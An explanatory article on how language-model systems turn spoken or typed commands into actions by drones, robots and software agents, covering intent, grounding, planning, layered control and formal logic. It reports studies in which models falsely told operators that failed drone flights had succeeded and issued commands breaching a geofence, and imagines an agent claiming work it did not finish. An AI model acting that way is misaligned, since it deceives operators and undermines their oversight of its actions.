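# How AI systems turn high-level human commands into actions by robots and software agents

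## What happens between a spoken order and a machine's action?

Natural-language control means directing robots, drones and software agents with ordinary speech or writing instead of joysticks, menus or code. A person, called the operator, gives a short command and may correct or cancel it. The part of the AI system called the interpreter turns the command into tasks that a machine can perform. Today the interpreter is usually a language model, a neural network trained on very large amounts of text that produces its output piece by piece, predicting each piece from everything before it. Quartey (2026) points out in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that the same mechanism can produce an English sentence, a program or a logical formula, and that a highly probable output does not necessarily keep the user's meaning.

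Suppose an operator tells a group of drones, "Check the two bridges within ten minutes, and stay away from the school." The operator's intent, meaning the result they want and the limits on how the machines may reach it, includes more than the command states. They probably also want pictures sharp enough to show damage, and they want the drones to come back.

A system turns a spoken order into a finished job in five stages: receiving the words, working out the intent, grounding, planning, and carrying out the plan and reporting the result. An error at one stage can pass through all the later ones. For example, if the system identifies the wrong bridge, the planner can still produce a flawless plan for it. Similarly, Quartey points out that a formal plan can satisfy its specification even when the specification misstates the instruction.

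### The five stages

If the operator speaks, software must first transcribe the speech, and it may lose a number by writing "to bridges" for "two bridges". Ameri, Giacomossi and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Voice Command for Multi-UAV Swarms Using Small Language Models*, found such errors when they tested spoken commands for a group of drones. Their transcripts had "to" and "too" for "two", "drown" for "drone", and "Sophie" for "show feed". A small language model then turned each transcript into a structured record that named the action and the drone or team addressed. Both were correct in 50.6% of cases with clean audio and 42.5% with background noise. Instructing the model to allow for words that sound alike raised these figures to 70.5% and 62.9%. For instance, because a number normally follows the word "drone", the model could correct "drone tree" to "drone three".

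The team made the test hard on purpose by using synthetic voices in eleven accents, some difficult even for people to follow, and by leaving the drone's name out of about 15% of commands. A trained operator with a good microphone should get better results, but the team has not yet tested the system with real users.

Even after a system recognizes the words of an order correctly, it must work out what they mean. It might interpret "stay away from the school" as "do not land there", which would let a drone fly low over the playground. Ameri and colleagues saw a similar confusion between "abort" and "suspend". In their system, "abort" ends the mission and makes the drone return or land, while "suspend" makes it hover where it is. An operator who says "stop what you are doing" could mean either. A command is ambiguous when it has two or more reasonable readings that lead to different actions.

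"Stay away" is also difficult because it applies to the whole flight, and a system that records only the destination loses that requirement. The form in which the interpreter records the intent therefore matters. *A Survey of Robotic Language Grounding* (Cohen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of writing "avoid the red room". One is a short logical formula, "not red room". The other is a list of moves (north, north, west, west and so on) that happens to go round the room in one particular building. If a door is shut and the robot needs a new route, the formula still rules out the red room, while the list of moves gives no sign that the room should be avoided.

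Grounding means linking the words in a command to particular objects, places, files or machines. *Robots That Use Language* (Tellex, Gopalan and colleagues, 2020) gives the example "Pick up the cup". The robot has to match the word "cup" to a pattern in its camera image, then find a grip that will lift the cup, if possible without spilling water that the speaker never mentioned. For the drones, "the two bridges" has to become two positions on a map. In a town with three bridges, the system may choose the wrong one, and the drone will still carry out the inspection properly. Better recognition does not remove the problem. Quartey notes that a vision system can correctly recognise a red book and still pick the wrong one. For the school, the system needs a boundary and a distance that counts as "away", not just a point on the map.

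Planning determines which drone goes where, by what route and in what order. The planner usually builds the plan from skills, which are actions the machine can already perform and the interpreter can call by name, such as "take off". *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) explains how a language model given a description of a drone's functions can convert "survey the perimeter at 20 m" into waypoints, the positions the drone must fly through, without training for that task. For the bridges, the planner might find a safe route round the school that takes twelve minutes. The drone could carry out each step, but the plan would fail because it takes too long. To detect this before take-off, some part of the system has to calculate the total time from the distances, speeds and filming time.

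Two variations on this stage are common. In one, software called an orchestrator divides a command among several machines and coordinates their work. The Pentagon has a programme for such software. The other uses a vision-language-action model (VLA), a single neural network that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs the robot's movements without first writing a plan.

In many systems, the language model acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run one function with stated arguments, for example "go to" with a latitude, a longitude and a height. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, built a server that offers 98 such functions to any language model and passes the resulting commands to standard drone autopilots. They scored 1,037 trials, nearly all in simulation, using flight records rather than the models' own accounts.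 In 62 of the 124 failed trials, the model's closing report described the flight as a success.

Of the 62 false claims, 23 followed a server message that was true but easy to mistake for completion, most often "success" when the autopilot had accepted a movement command but the aircraft had not yet moved. Another 5 followed a server message that wrongly reported the mission as complete. The remaining 34 came from the models alone. An operator who reads "both bridges checked" therefore needs the flight record or the pictures to know whether it is true.

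### Three layers at three speeds

A language model is too slow to keep a drone in the air. In tests by Ramos Silva and Burke, the median time for one request and response ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds, depending on the model, and there was no upper limit on how long a single response could take. The autopilot corrects the aircraft's position and tilt hundreds of times a second, so designers divide the work among three layers. The interpreter works in seconds and decides, for example, that one drone will film the north bridge. The executive puts the steps in order (take off, reach the right height, fly to the bridge, film, return) and checks that each has finished before the next begins. The controller keeps the drone level and on course in the wind.

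The arrangement is older than language models. Robots of the early 1980s mostly sensed, planned and acted in sequence. Gat's *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998) describes how they failed when the world changed during planning, or when one step turned out badly and the robot carried on with the plan. Gat calls the result "running researcher syndrome" because researchers had to chase the robot to reach its stop button. Around 1990, at least three research groups developed the same three-part design more or less independently. Gat explains the similarity by the information each part keeps. The controller stores almost nothing and responds to its sensors, the executive (Gat's "sequencer") records what has happened so far, and the slow planner makes predictions about the future. Predictions can go out of date, so they should not control the motors directly. Gat adds that a controller may sometimes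 fail but should always detect when it has, so that the layers above can respond.

Recent drone systems also use layers but divide the work differently. *UAVGENT* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) counts the human operator as the top layer. Below the operator, a language model periodically checks and corrects the task against the latest positions of drones and targets, and a fast controller spread across the drones follows the resulting course. In *PEACE* (2026), the language model writes the whole mission plan in one pass, in a set format. An executor runs the plan, and a separate service checks every motion command before it reaches the motors.

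That separate service is an example of a fixed check, which is ordinary, predictable code that accepts or refuses each action regardless of the language model's output. A common one is the geofence, a boundary that the aircraft may not cross. In 110 simulated trials, Ramos Silva and Burke ordered models to fly a drone to a point 50 kilometres away, outside the fence. The models declined in 48 trials and issued the command in the other 62, and the server refused it every time. The server's checks added only about a tenth of a millisecond to a call, but they enforce only what someone has entered. A fence will keep the drones away from the school if the school is inside it, which depends on grounding.

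The executive's job is the one most easily assigned to the wrong component. In the simplest mode of the system built by Ramos Silva and Burke, the language model sequences the steps itself, turn by turn, and it failed most often in this mode. One mission asked for a hover of about ten seconds. Only 26 of 110 trials came within two seconds of that, and 53 ended the hover before the eighth second. A model has no clock and can let time pass only by making another call. This matters for any time-critical task, meaning one in which a correct action or a correction is of little or no use if it comes late. Code beneath the model should time the ten minutes in the bridge command.

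### The same command to a software agent

A software agent is a program in which a language model uses tool calls to operate other software, such as files, databases or e-mail. An engineer in a city's roads department might type the same thirteen words to one. Typing removes the risk of mishearing, but a typo can still change a number. "Check" now means reading the latest inspection reports and sensor data. "Stay away from the school" presumably means leaving the school's records unopened, but the interpreter could take it to mean that the agent may read them but not change them. Grounding links "the two bridges" to two database entries, but a renamed bridge may also have an old entry. The plan is a series of searches and file openings, and an overly broad search could use up the ten minutes. The agent may then report that it checked both bridges even though the second file never opened.

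Robots and software agents also use the same machinery. The software around the model, called a harness, sends it the request and descriptions of the available functions, runs the function calls the model requests, and returns the results until the model signals that the job is finished. Ramos Silva and Burke used one such loop for both kinds of work in a mission that required the model to find the nearest hospital with an online map service and then fly there and back. In the first scored round, 27 trials failed. After the team fixed three defects in its own server, the number fell to 14, so many of the failures came from the connecting software rather than from how the model interpreted the command.

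The lower layers are different for a software agent. It has no autopilot beneath it, and the database executes whatever it receives. The fixed check here would be a permission rule that denies the agent's account any access to the school's folder. People also have less time to step in, because a deletion may finish before anyone has read the log, while a drone takes a while to reach the wrong place.

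### Before language models

The best-known early system is SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote at MIT between 1968 and 1970. It followed typed English commands to move toy blocks on a table with a robot arm, all simulated on a screen. When a command was unclear, it asked the user what they meant, an approach that still looks sensible. *A Procedural Model of Language Understanding* (Winograd, 1973) reprints a conversation in which the user types "grasp the pyramid" while three pyramids stand on the table. The program replies that it does not understand which pyramid the user means. Later, unsure about "on top of", it offers two readings and asks the user to choose. Replies took 10 to 15 seconds on average, and Winograd had chosen a tiny world so that the program could have complete information about every object. In a 1991 interview, he said that the famous dialogue had been worked through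 line by line, with no attempt to make a program that other people could use.

For real machines, engineers wrote grammars by hand or restricted the operator to a set list of voice commands. Craparo and Feron's *Natural Language Processing in the Control of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2004) describes a program based on air traffic control phrases, from which controllers had already removed much of the ambiguity. The program turned "taxi to runway three via zulu" into a record with a destination, a route and an addressee. A second component checked each command against the state of the aircraft and read accepted commands back to the controller. It rejected nonsense such as "follow that temperature to the runway", and also an instruction to climb to ten thousand feet when the aircraft was already at twelve thousand. A related system took typed commands in a flight demonstration at NASA Dryden,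 which Craparo and Feron describe as the first known flight of a vehicle under natural-language control. It worked in typical operations but could not handle emergencies.

Hand-written systems of this kind handled pronouns well and could support formal guarantees about a robot's behaviour, but Tellex and colleagues report that they took long to build and tended to fail on unexpected phrasing from untrained users. Up to 2020, the main alternative was the learned parser, a program that learns from many examples, often sentences paired with their formal meanings, to work out a sentence's structure and meaning. Ready-made parsers had learned mostly from newspapers and similar text, and did worse on robot commands, which are full of imperatives and spatial terms. Examples that paired robot commands with logical formulas were scarce.

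Language models largely removed that shortage, since a few examples in the prompt can replace a training set. Cohen and colleagues describe two influential systems. In SayCan (2022), a language model picks from a list of existing skills. In Code as Policies (2023), it writes a short Python program for the robot. Cohen and colleagues judge that translating human language into a formal language has become much easier, and that the harder questions are now which formal language to use and how to connect it to the physical world. Hand-written grammars had the advantage of rejecting any sentence they had no rule for, but a language model produces some output for almost any sentence, so it may turn an incomplete command into a plan instead of returning an error.

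## Why does a command rarely say everything the machine needs?

The command "Check the two bridges within ten minutes, and stay away from the school" would probably be enough for a colleague who inspected those bridges last year. That colleague knows which bridges the operator looks after, what a useful picture shows and how the school reacted the last time a drone flew over it. The interpreter has only the words of the command and whatever background its designers have supplied.

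People leave things out even when they have the complete instruction in front of them. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an earlier study in which participants had to pass on a full instruction over chat. They conveyed all of it only about a third of the time.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty

An order can be unclear for several reasons, and each needs a different fix. In *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*, Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) argue that robotics researchers mix up the three terms in the title, which makes their studies hard to compare. They start from the dictionary meanings and separate the terms by cause.

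A command is ambiguous when its wording has several distinct readings, and choosing one of them resolves the ambiguity. For example, "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when there are several apples on the table. In the drone order, "within ten minutes" can be as ambiguous as "the two bridges", because the ten minutes could start at the order or at take-off.

A command is vague when it uses a concept without a sharp boundary, such as "near" or "thoroughly". "Stay away from the school" is vague because the words don't specify whether 80 metres is too close or 120 metres is far enough. A vague command doesn't have a short list of possible meanings to choose from, so somebody has to set a cutoff, and any cutoff will be slightly arbitrary.

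Uncertainty is missing knowledge of the world. A robot may receive a clear order to pick up a toy car from under the table but be unable to see the car. The sensible next step is to move and look. Similarly, the drones may have no information on whether scaffolding hides the north bridge. Sun and colleagues distinguish this kind of uncertainty, which more observation can remove, from uncertainty that arises from chance. For example, looking beforehand cannot rule out that a person will step into the robot's path.

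One phrase can combine several problems. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" doesn't specify which table or how close. The boundaries between categories can also be unclear. Sun and colleagues call "another room" ambiguous, although the speaker may be content with any other room. They ran no experiment, so the value of their scheme lies in matching problems to remedies. For instance, a system that only chooses between readings will not detect that "away" needs a distance.

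None of the three terms quite covers a requirement that the operator never mentioned. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested software agents on this kind of gap, using 48 computer tasks written in seven versions each. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context (such as which files to use) or the limits were either ambiguous or missing. Five language models were each tested in four harnesses, for a total of 20,160 runs.

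With complete instructions, the agents finished the task in 77.0% of runs and kept to the limits in 98.7%. Without a stated goal, they finished in only 13.8%. Without stated limits, they finished in 77.5% but kept to the limits in only 4.7%, and no run did both. This shows how seldom an agent stays within an unstated limit by its own judgement, though the test deliberately included tools that led outside the limits. It does not measure disobedience, since the agents never received the limits. An operator will usually notice a missing goal because the work does not get done, but may not notice a missing limit because the finished job can look fine.

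### Commander's intent

In the military, commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired result, which lets subordinates adapt when the plan fails. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to the Prussian Army about 150 years ago. Australian doctrine sums it up as "what not how", meaning that the commander sets the result and its limits, and subordinates choose the means.

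For the bridges, a statement of intent might read: "The council must decide by noon whether lorries may use either bridge, and parents have complained about drones over the playground." If smoke blocks the route to the south bridge, a subordinate who knows the intent can film that bridge from the far bank, or finish the north bridge and try the south one again at eleven. A subordinate with only the original order couldn't tell that either would be acceptable.

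Such statements are hard to write. *Defining "Soldier Intent" in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes 97 of them, which ran from 21 to 484 words and often departed from the Army's own guidance. The report also describes a 2007 experiment by Winner and colleagues, in which statements that gave priorities, such as how much risk or cost to accept, led to better shared understanding and adaptation than statements that prescribed particular actions.

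Hepworth and colleagues answer "Yes and No" to whether the idea carries over to machines, adopting an assessment made in 2020, before today's language models. A statement of intent can set bounds on what a machine may do. But whether the machine can apply it depends on how well it can make sense of confused situations, which are when a subordinate most needs the statement. The assessment also rules out mutual trust, because a machine cannot return a commander's confidence.

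### How well people do it

*Communicating Intent and Imparting Presence*, by Shattuck, a lieutenant colonel in the US Army, describes research carried out with David Woods and published in 2000 that measured how well commander's intent worked between officers. Four active-duty battalions took part: two armoured battalions, one of mechanised infantry and a cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack, and had a week to turn it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. Four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to their superior. The company commanders thought the exercise was only practice in writing orders.

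An investigator read all these orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion, both describing situations that the companies' plans didn't cover. In one, something kept a company from carrying out its own mission, but it could still serve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, the company had finished its mission easily and had to decide what to do next. The statement of intent contained enough information to deal with both situations.

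The battalion commanders first said how they expected each company commander to respond, then judged whether the company commanders' actual answers matched. The 16 company commanders had two reports each, making 32 cases, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 as matches (53%). Shattuck found six of the 17 doubtful. In three, the company commander had misread the situation and reached the expected answer by coincidence. In the other three, the answers differed substantially, but the battalion commander felt that the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Excluding those six leaves 11 matches in 32 cases (34%).

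The successful company commanders first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and the statement of intent in the battalion order, and recognised that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before acting. The unsuccessful ones generally did not refer to the statement of intent. Some kept to their assigned mission while nearby events threatened the larger aim, and a few waited for more information before acting. One chose to reposition the company when there was no time to do so. In some cases the two commanders disagreed about what a standard term such as "delay" meant. How long they had worked together, which ranged from one week to 21 months, made no visible difference.

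The result suggests that even human subordinates can miss what a superior intends. These officers shared a profession and its vocabulary, had a week to prepare, and had already briefed their plans back. But the 34% is a poor benchmark for machines. The situations were surprises, so the figure doesn't measure how often people misread routine orders. The sample was also small. Even if all 32 cases had been independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 20% to 52%. A match meant agreement with the response the superior had in mind, so a different move that served the purpose equally well could count as a failure. No machine took part, so a system's score of 60% on some other test would not show that it had outperformed the company commanders.

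The officers' pattern of failure applies to AI systems more readily than the percentage does. Many of their answers suggest that they did not have the statement of intent, whereas software can give it to the interpreter with every planning request. The resulting plan may still not follow it.

*A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) compares people and software more directly, using the board game Risk. Players placed their troops, recorded their goals and limits on a form, and then described their strategy in their own words. Right after a tutorial, other people tried to reconstruct the form from the description and the map. On average, they got 1.87 of 6 goals and 4.28 of 8 limits right. An early version of ChatGPT got 2.10 and 3.80. A small model that the team trained on its collection of about a thousand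 descriptions got 2.76 and 5.53.

Part of the error came from the form, because players had to rate each goal from −100 to 100 and used the scale differently. The small model also had an advantage over the human readers because it was trained on forms that many other players had filled in. Its result suggests that a system trained on one group's way of speaking can interpret it better than a human stranger can.

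### A scale from literal orders to unstated knowledge

Holder's report sorts orders into seven types by how much the robot must work out or already know. The table adapts these types to the bridges.

| Type | What the order leaves to the machine | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | The exact path | "Fly to this map point and film" |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Which object or place the speaker means | "Film the bridge behind the mill" |
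| 3. Performance condition | What an abstract condition means in practice | "Film it without disturbing anyone" |
| 4. Determining the tasks | Which actions serve the goal | "Find out whether the bridges are damaged" |
| 5. Adapting to change | When to alter or abandon the task | During the inspection, a drone's camera shows someone in the river |
| 6. Several people | Whose words count, and what each person is referring to | An engineer and a police officer both give instructions |
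| 7. No regular human input | Which tasks to take on at all | "Keep watch on the town's bridges this winter" |

In Holder's view, only orders of type 4 and above really test whether a robot can act on intent. Below that, the robot is given its task and has some freedom in how to carry it out. A single order can span several types. "The two bridges" is a type 2 problem and "stay away from the school" is type 3. If the only safe route takes twelve minutes, the order becomes type 5, because the robot can't meet every requirement. Holder built the scale from published research and conversations with practitioners, without testing it on robots, and warns that the ranking by difficulty may differ in practice.

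The scale depends on the difference between explicit intent, which people state in orders and procedures, and implicit intent, which they absorb through shared experience. People who share less experience need to say more. In 2017, Holder did not expect robots to use much implicit knowledge in the near future, and thought designers would have to write the necessary parts as rules. Language models have since made general implicit knowledge much easier to supply. They are less likely to have learned the habits of a particular battalion or roads department, since those habits may never have been written down.

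### Orders that say too much

Commands can also contain details that the operator does not care about. In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) asked 61 people to give tasks to a simulated hospital delivery robot in five phases. Participants first described the task in plain language, then built it from ready-made steps such as "move to" and "grab". Next, software removed every step that a later one implied, such as fetching a medicine before delivering it, though participants could put steps back. They then marked where only the result mattered, and finally which steps could happen in any order.

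Thirty participants received a fixed goal: a patient must have ibuprofen and a doctor in intensive care must have an X-ray file. The other 31 chose their own task. The average list shrank from 9.5 steps to 3.9 among people who achieved the fixed goal, and from 5.9 to 3.2 for self-chosen tasks.

When the researchers moved objects around the hospital, the robot needed fewer actions with the trimmed lists than with the original ones. For the fixed goal, it averaged 17.8 actions with the trimmed lists and 25.1 with the originals. For self-chosen tasks, the averages were 9.5 and 11.5. The original lists sent the robot to places it no longer needed to visit.

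The software could delete surplus steps from an order, but it could not repair an incomplete one, because it could not detect that someone had forgotten the X-ray file. After the software trimmed the 28 usable lists for the fixed goal, 21 achieved both parts of the goal, five achieved one part and two achieved neither. The participants' later revisions did not change those numbers.

Words about sequence were also hard to interpret. The fixed goal set no order, yet 76.7% of participants who received it used words such as "then" or "next", compared with 22.6% of those with their own task. Some did intend an order. One participant thought that a patient's medicine should come before files for staff. The same problem arises when a drone system receives "film the north bridge, then the south bridge", because the operator may need the north bridge filmed first or may simply have thought of it first.

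Li and Porfirio present the method as a way to uncover true intent, but they could compare the results with a known intent only for the fixed goal. For self-chosen tasks, they showed only that the plans became shorter and sturdier. In that group, 40% of participants restored at least one step that the software had cut, so it often removed details they wanted to keep. The study used a web page with no physical robot, and the method's five phases of refinement take too long for time-critical orders.

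### Should the operator adapt, or the machine?

One response is to have operators learn a restricted command language, with a fixed vocabulary and a single meaning for each phrase. Craparo and Feron's early system was based on air traffic control phrases, which worked this way. Hepworth and colleagues describe a newer example, JSwarm, a language for directing groups of robots. It borrows its structure from Jingulu, an Aboriginal Australian language, and its phrases correspond directly to instructions that a computer can process. Holder also favours limiting a robot's vocabulary to the situations it is likely to encounter, because explaining everything to the robot could otherwise take the operator more work than the robot saves.

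This predictability requires operators to have training and limits what they can express. One participant in the Distill study could not describe the desired task with the available steps, and another wanted to give the robot alternatives, which the interface did not allow. People can also disagree about what a fixed vocabulary means, as Shattuck's officers did about "delay", an official Army term. A command can still be incomplete, too. "Inspect bridge two, inspect bridge three" could follow every rule of a restricted language and leave out the school.

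The opposite view is that people should speak normally and machines should work out the rest. The US Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, has committed $100 million to a similar approach. Its prize competition calls for software that takes orders in plain language instead of through menus, according to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026). But the unit wants that language to express "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities", so it still expects the operator to state the limits.

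Inferring missing details works well when the speaker is predictable. In *When Contextual Inference Fails*, Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026) gave three 2025 language models instructions for building with coloured blocks. Some instructions omitted the colour or the number of blocks, and the natural guess was that these matched the previous structure. With a speaker for whom that guess was always right, the models made it in 89% to 98% of cases without seeing any examples.

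With a second speaker, the guess was wrong for 8 of every 12 incomplete instructions. Two of the models reported clearly lower confidence in that speaker's incomplete instructions but did not change their behaviour to match. When the researchers let the models ask questions for a small points penalty, one model almost never asked, and the other two asked both speakers about equally often. Human participants who asked questions did so more often with the unreliable speaker (37% of trials against 28%). A system that fills gaps well for a careful operator may therefore keep filling them incorrectly for a careless one.

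The way a model fills in what a command leaves out can also change without warning. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested three language models on requirements the user had not stated. The models met 41.1% of these almost perfectly, but on average they did 22.6% worse when a requirement was unstated. They often opened with a summary without being asked, but special cases such as weather warnings were hard to predict. When developers updated the models, performance slipped almost twice as often on unstated requirements as on stated ones. The models are now old, but the risk still matters to anyone who relies on a model to fill gaps in the same way each time, because an order that worked last month may produce a different flight after an update.

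On this evidence, machines can infer routine details, where a wrong guess does little harm or is easy to see, but operators should state the limits. In Huang and colleagues' results, compliance was 98.7% with complete instructions, 46.6% when the limits were ambiguous and 4.7% when they were missing. Plain language is good enough for a limit if it includes the number, as in "stay at least 150 metres from the school".

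A limit that applies to every flight, such as the school's boundary, belongs in a fixed check that someone enters once, not in each spoken order. If anything else in the order is unclear, the machine can ask the operator or read back its interpretation before acting. Both methods still depend on something reminding the operator of the limit, so an operator who has forgotten the school may well approve a plan that flies over it.

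## How does a language model turn a command into a plan?

After interpreting a command, the interpreter has to write it in a form the machine can carry out. It can pick actions one at a time from a list of skills, write a program, make a series of tool calls, or write a logical formula and leave a separate planner to find the route. A VLA, which outputs movement directly, may not need a written plan. The choice of form affects whether the plan can include a limit such as "stay away from the school."

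### Choosing from a list of skills

A language model asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, even if the robot doesn't have one. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) describes SayCan, an early Google system that limited the model to things its robot could do. The robot had wheels and one arm and worked in an office kitchen. Each of its skills had a short description, such as "find a sponge", and SayCan chose among the skills by multiplying two probabilities for each.

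The language model supplied a probability that the skill was a useful next step. It did not write freely. SayCan gave it the instruction and the steps taken so far, then read off how probable each description on the list was as the continuation. A separate network, trained by trial and error in a simulator, supplied the probability that the skill would succeed from the robot's current position, judging by the camera image. The rule was:

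score of a skill = P(useful next step, given the instruction and the steps so far) × P(success, given the current state)

The robot performed the skill with the highest score, added it to the steps taken, and scored the whole list again. It stopped when "done" scored highest. The multiplication assumes that a failed skill brings the robot no closer to the goal.

Suppose a drone is standing on the ground and the command is "check the north bridge". With invented numbers, the first choice might look like this:

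| Skill | Useful next step | Would succeed now | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film the north bridge | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Fly to the north bridge | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| Take off | 0.15 | 0.95 | 0.143 |

The language model alone would have chosen filming, but the drone takes off first because no other action on the list is likely to succeed from the ground. Once the drone is in the air, its chance of reaching the bridge might rise to 0.90. Even if the usefulness of flying there stayed at 0.30, that action's score would be 0.30 × 0.90 = 0.27, and the drone would do it next.

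The same arithmetic can pick one meaning of an ambiguous command for a bad reason. If the command is "check the bridge", the model might give the north bridge 0.40 and the south bridge 0.38. A headwind on the way north could cut the chance of success there to 0.80, compared with 0.95 for the south. The scores are then 0.32 and 0.36, so the drone flies south because that flight is easier. The drone can ask which bridge the user meant only if a designer has added asking to its list of skills.

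Ahn and colleagues tested 101 instructions in a copy of the kitchen, with people judging the results. SayCan chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and carried out 74% successfully. In the real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. When the team used the language model's scores without the success estimates, the share of correct plans in the copy fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest for instructions that depended on what the robot had already done, where the share fell from 64% to 18%.

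The language model caused 65% of the errors. It often stopped too early on long tasks, for example after bringing only one of two objects, and it had trouble with negation, as in a request for a snack other than an apple. Prompting the model to write a short explanation before the scoring helped with negation, though Ahn and colleagues show this only in a few examples.

Choosing the right skills also did not guarantee that they worked. After the team added skills for using a drawer, SayCan planned all 21 drawer requests correctly but completed only 33% of them. A skill list also contains only actions, so a ten-minute limit would not appear in the plan. Cohen and colleagues point out that such systems leave the language model to keep track of constraints, order and conditions by itself.

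### Writing a program

Later in 2022, another Google team let the model write the robot's program instead. In Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, the prompt lists the functions the robot offers and gives a few instructions with matching code. The new instruction goes at the end as a comment, and the model continues with Python. For a drone, the result might look like this:

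```
# film the north bridge, but come home if the battery drops below 30 percent
fly_to("north bridge")
while not fully_filmed("north bridge"):
    if battery_percent() < 30:
        break
    film_next_section("north bridge")
return_home()
```

The `while` line repeats the filming until the bridge is covered, and the `if` line ends it early when the battery is low. A fixed list of steps could not contain that condition. A program can also calculate, so it can move a drinks can "a bit to the right" by reading the can's position and adding ten centimetres. SayCan would have needed a ready-made skill for that exact movement.

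The ten centimetres are the model's guess at what "a bit" means. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a model responded to "faster" by doubling the speed from 0.1 to 0.2. Such guesses are convenient, but they hide the vagueness of the command, because a guessed number in a program looks the same as one the operator gave.

If a program called a function that did not exist, the system had the model write it, along with any missing functions it called in turn. On 37 robot-themed programming problems, this raised the best model's score from 81% to 95%. The system refused to run programs that imported other software or used certain Python commands that can run hidden code. This check protects the computer but does not restrict where the robot's arm moves.

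In a simulation with ten coloured blocks and ten bowls, the programs succeeded in 97% of trials on familiar multi-step tasks and 89% on familiar tasks that needed geometry, such as placing blocks along a diagonal. With new kinds of instruction and new objects, the success rates fell to 80% and 62%. A network trained on 30,000 demonstrations succeeded in 97% of trials on the familiar geometry tasks, but about 0% on the new ones.

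Liang and colleagues note that their method assumes every instruction is feasible and gives no way to tell beforehand whether a program is correct. A program can run without errors and still do the wrong job. According to *Beyond NL2Code*, a 2026 survey of code-writing models, the main difficulty in the physical world is that code consists of discrete symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous and partly random. `fly_to("north bridge")` is one line of code, but depending on the wind, the robot could end up in many different places.

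### What robots use in 2026

Both systems have been superseded, but today's agents still use their ideas. They write programs, run them, read the results and revise the programs. They also make tool calls one at a time. To photograph the bridges, an agent might call "take off" with a height of 40 metres, read the reply, call "go to" with the north bridge's coordinates, read the drone's new position, and then request a picture.

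The two methods differ in when the model makes its decisions. With tool calls, the model can react to each result, including unexpected ones, but the machine has to wait for each decision. At the pace of the slowest model in Ramos Silva and Burke's drone tests, the machine would spend about two minutes waiting during a mission of 40 calls. A program runs without those pauses, but it can respond only to events that the model wrote it to handle.

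How well this works depends on what the functions already do. *CaP-X* (2026) notes that earlier code-writing systems often relied on powerful functions designed by people, which made it hard to tell how much of their success came from the model. For example, a single function that places one object on another already does most of a tabletop task. Agents given simpler functions became substantially more robust when they could try several times and read feedback from each attempt. An agent built on these findings came close to human reliability on several tasks, in simulation and on real robots.

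*CodeActionBench* (2026) gave agents no exact object positions or ready-made grasps. Across nine combinations of model and software, success on 25 simulated tasks for two-armed robots ranged from 2.7% to 73.3%. Some failed attempts still moved the robot through the right intermediate positions. A gripper can be in the right place without holding anything, so positions alone would not show that the robot had completed the task.

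*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test. Eight agents attempted 456 simulated tasks, and they could control the robot directly, write programs to control it, or train a network to do so. Under conditions like a real robot's, with only sensor readings and normally no chance to start again, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, solved 34% of the tasks, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 25% and Gemini 4 Argon with 24%. The team had removed tasks that looked easy or that a smaller model had already solved, so these are not success rates for everyday jobs.

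In a second version of 391 of the tasks, agents could read the simulator's exact state and restart as often as they liked. GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of these and 30% of the realistic versions. Restarting helped it more than knowing exactly where things were. The agent can therefore often find a working plan eventually, but it is much less likely to get it right on the first try, and a drone over a real bridge may have only one try.

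In the realistic tests, the simulated world normally paused while the agent was thinking. Wang and colleagues also ran 54 tasks in which the world kept moving, and GPT-6 Astra's total fell from 23 to 17. The agents also went from mostly controlling the robot directly to mostly writing programs.

Commercial systems often combine a planning model with other software that produces the movement. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) announced a new planning model from Google in July. The model divides up the task, calls tools and judges from video whether the current step is finished, according to the Chinese news site 虎嗅网 (*Google发布Gemini Robotics ER 2预览版，开放具身推理模型API*, 2026). To tidy a table, it decides what to pick up first and where to put it. It sends no signals to the motors, so it passes the movement to a grasping model, a motion planner or the robot's own interface.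 The preview version still had problems with delays, invented details and errors in position. Google's VLAs handle movement, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced the newest of them in November.

This division of labour is close to SayCan's, except that the planner now receives feedback during execution. SayCan's only feedback was its success estimates, so its next choice might not account for a failed skill.

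### Translating the command into logic

A skill list and a program mostly describe what the machine should do. A formula in temporal logic describes what must be true and when, and leaves a planner to find actions that make it true. A few symbols cover most commands:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| F p | eventually | p is true at some moment |
| G p | always | p is true at every moment |
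| p U q | until | q becomes true at some moment, and p is true up to then |
| F[0,10] p | eventually, with a time bound | p is true at some moment from 0 to 10 minutes |

AND and OR join the pieces, and NOT negates them. If "school" means that a drone is within 150 metres of the school, then G NOT school means that every drone must stay outside that distance for the whole flight. Signal temporal logic is the version with time bounds and measured quantities. Linear temporal logic lacks both and covers only the order of events, so "eventually" has no deadline, and an inspection next month would satisfy it.

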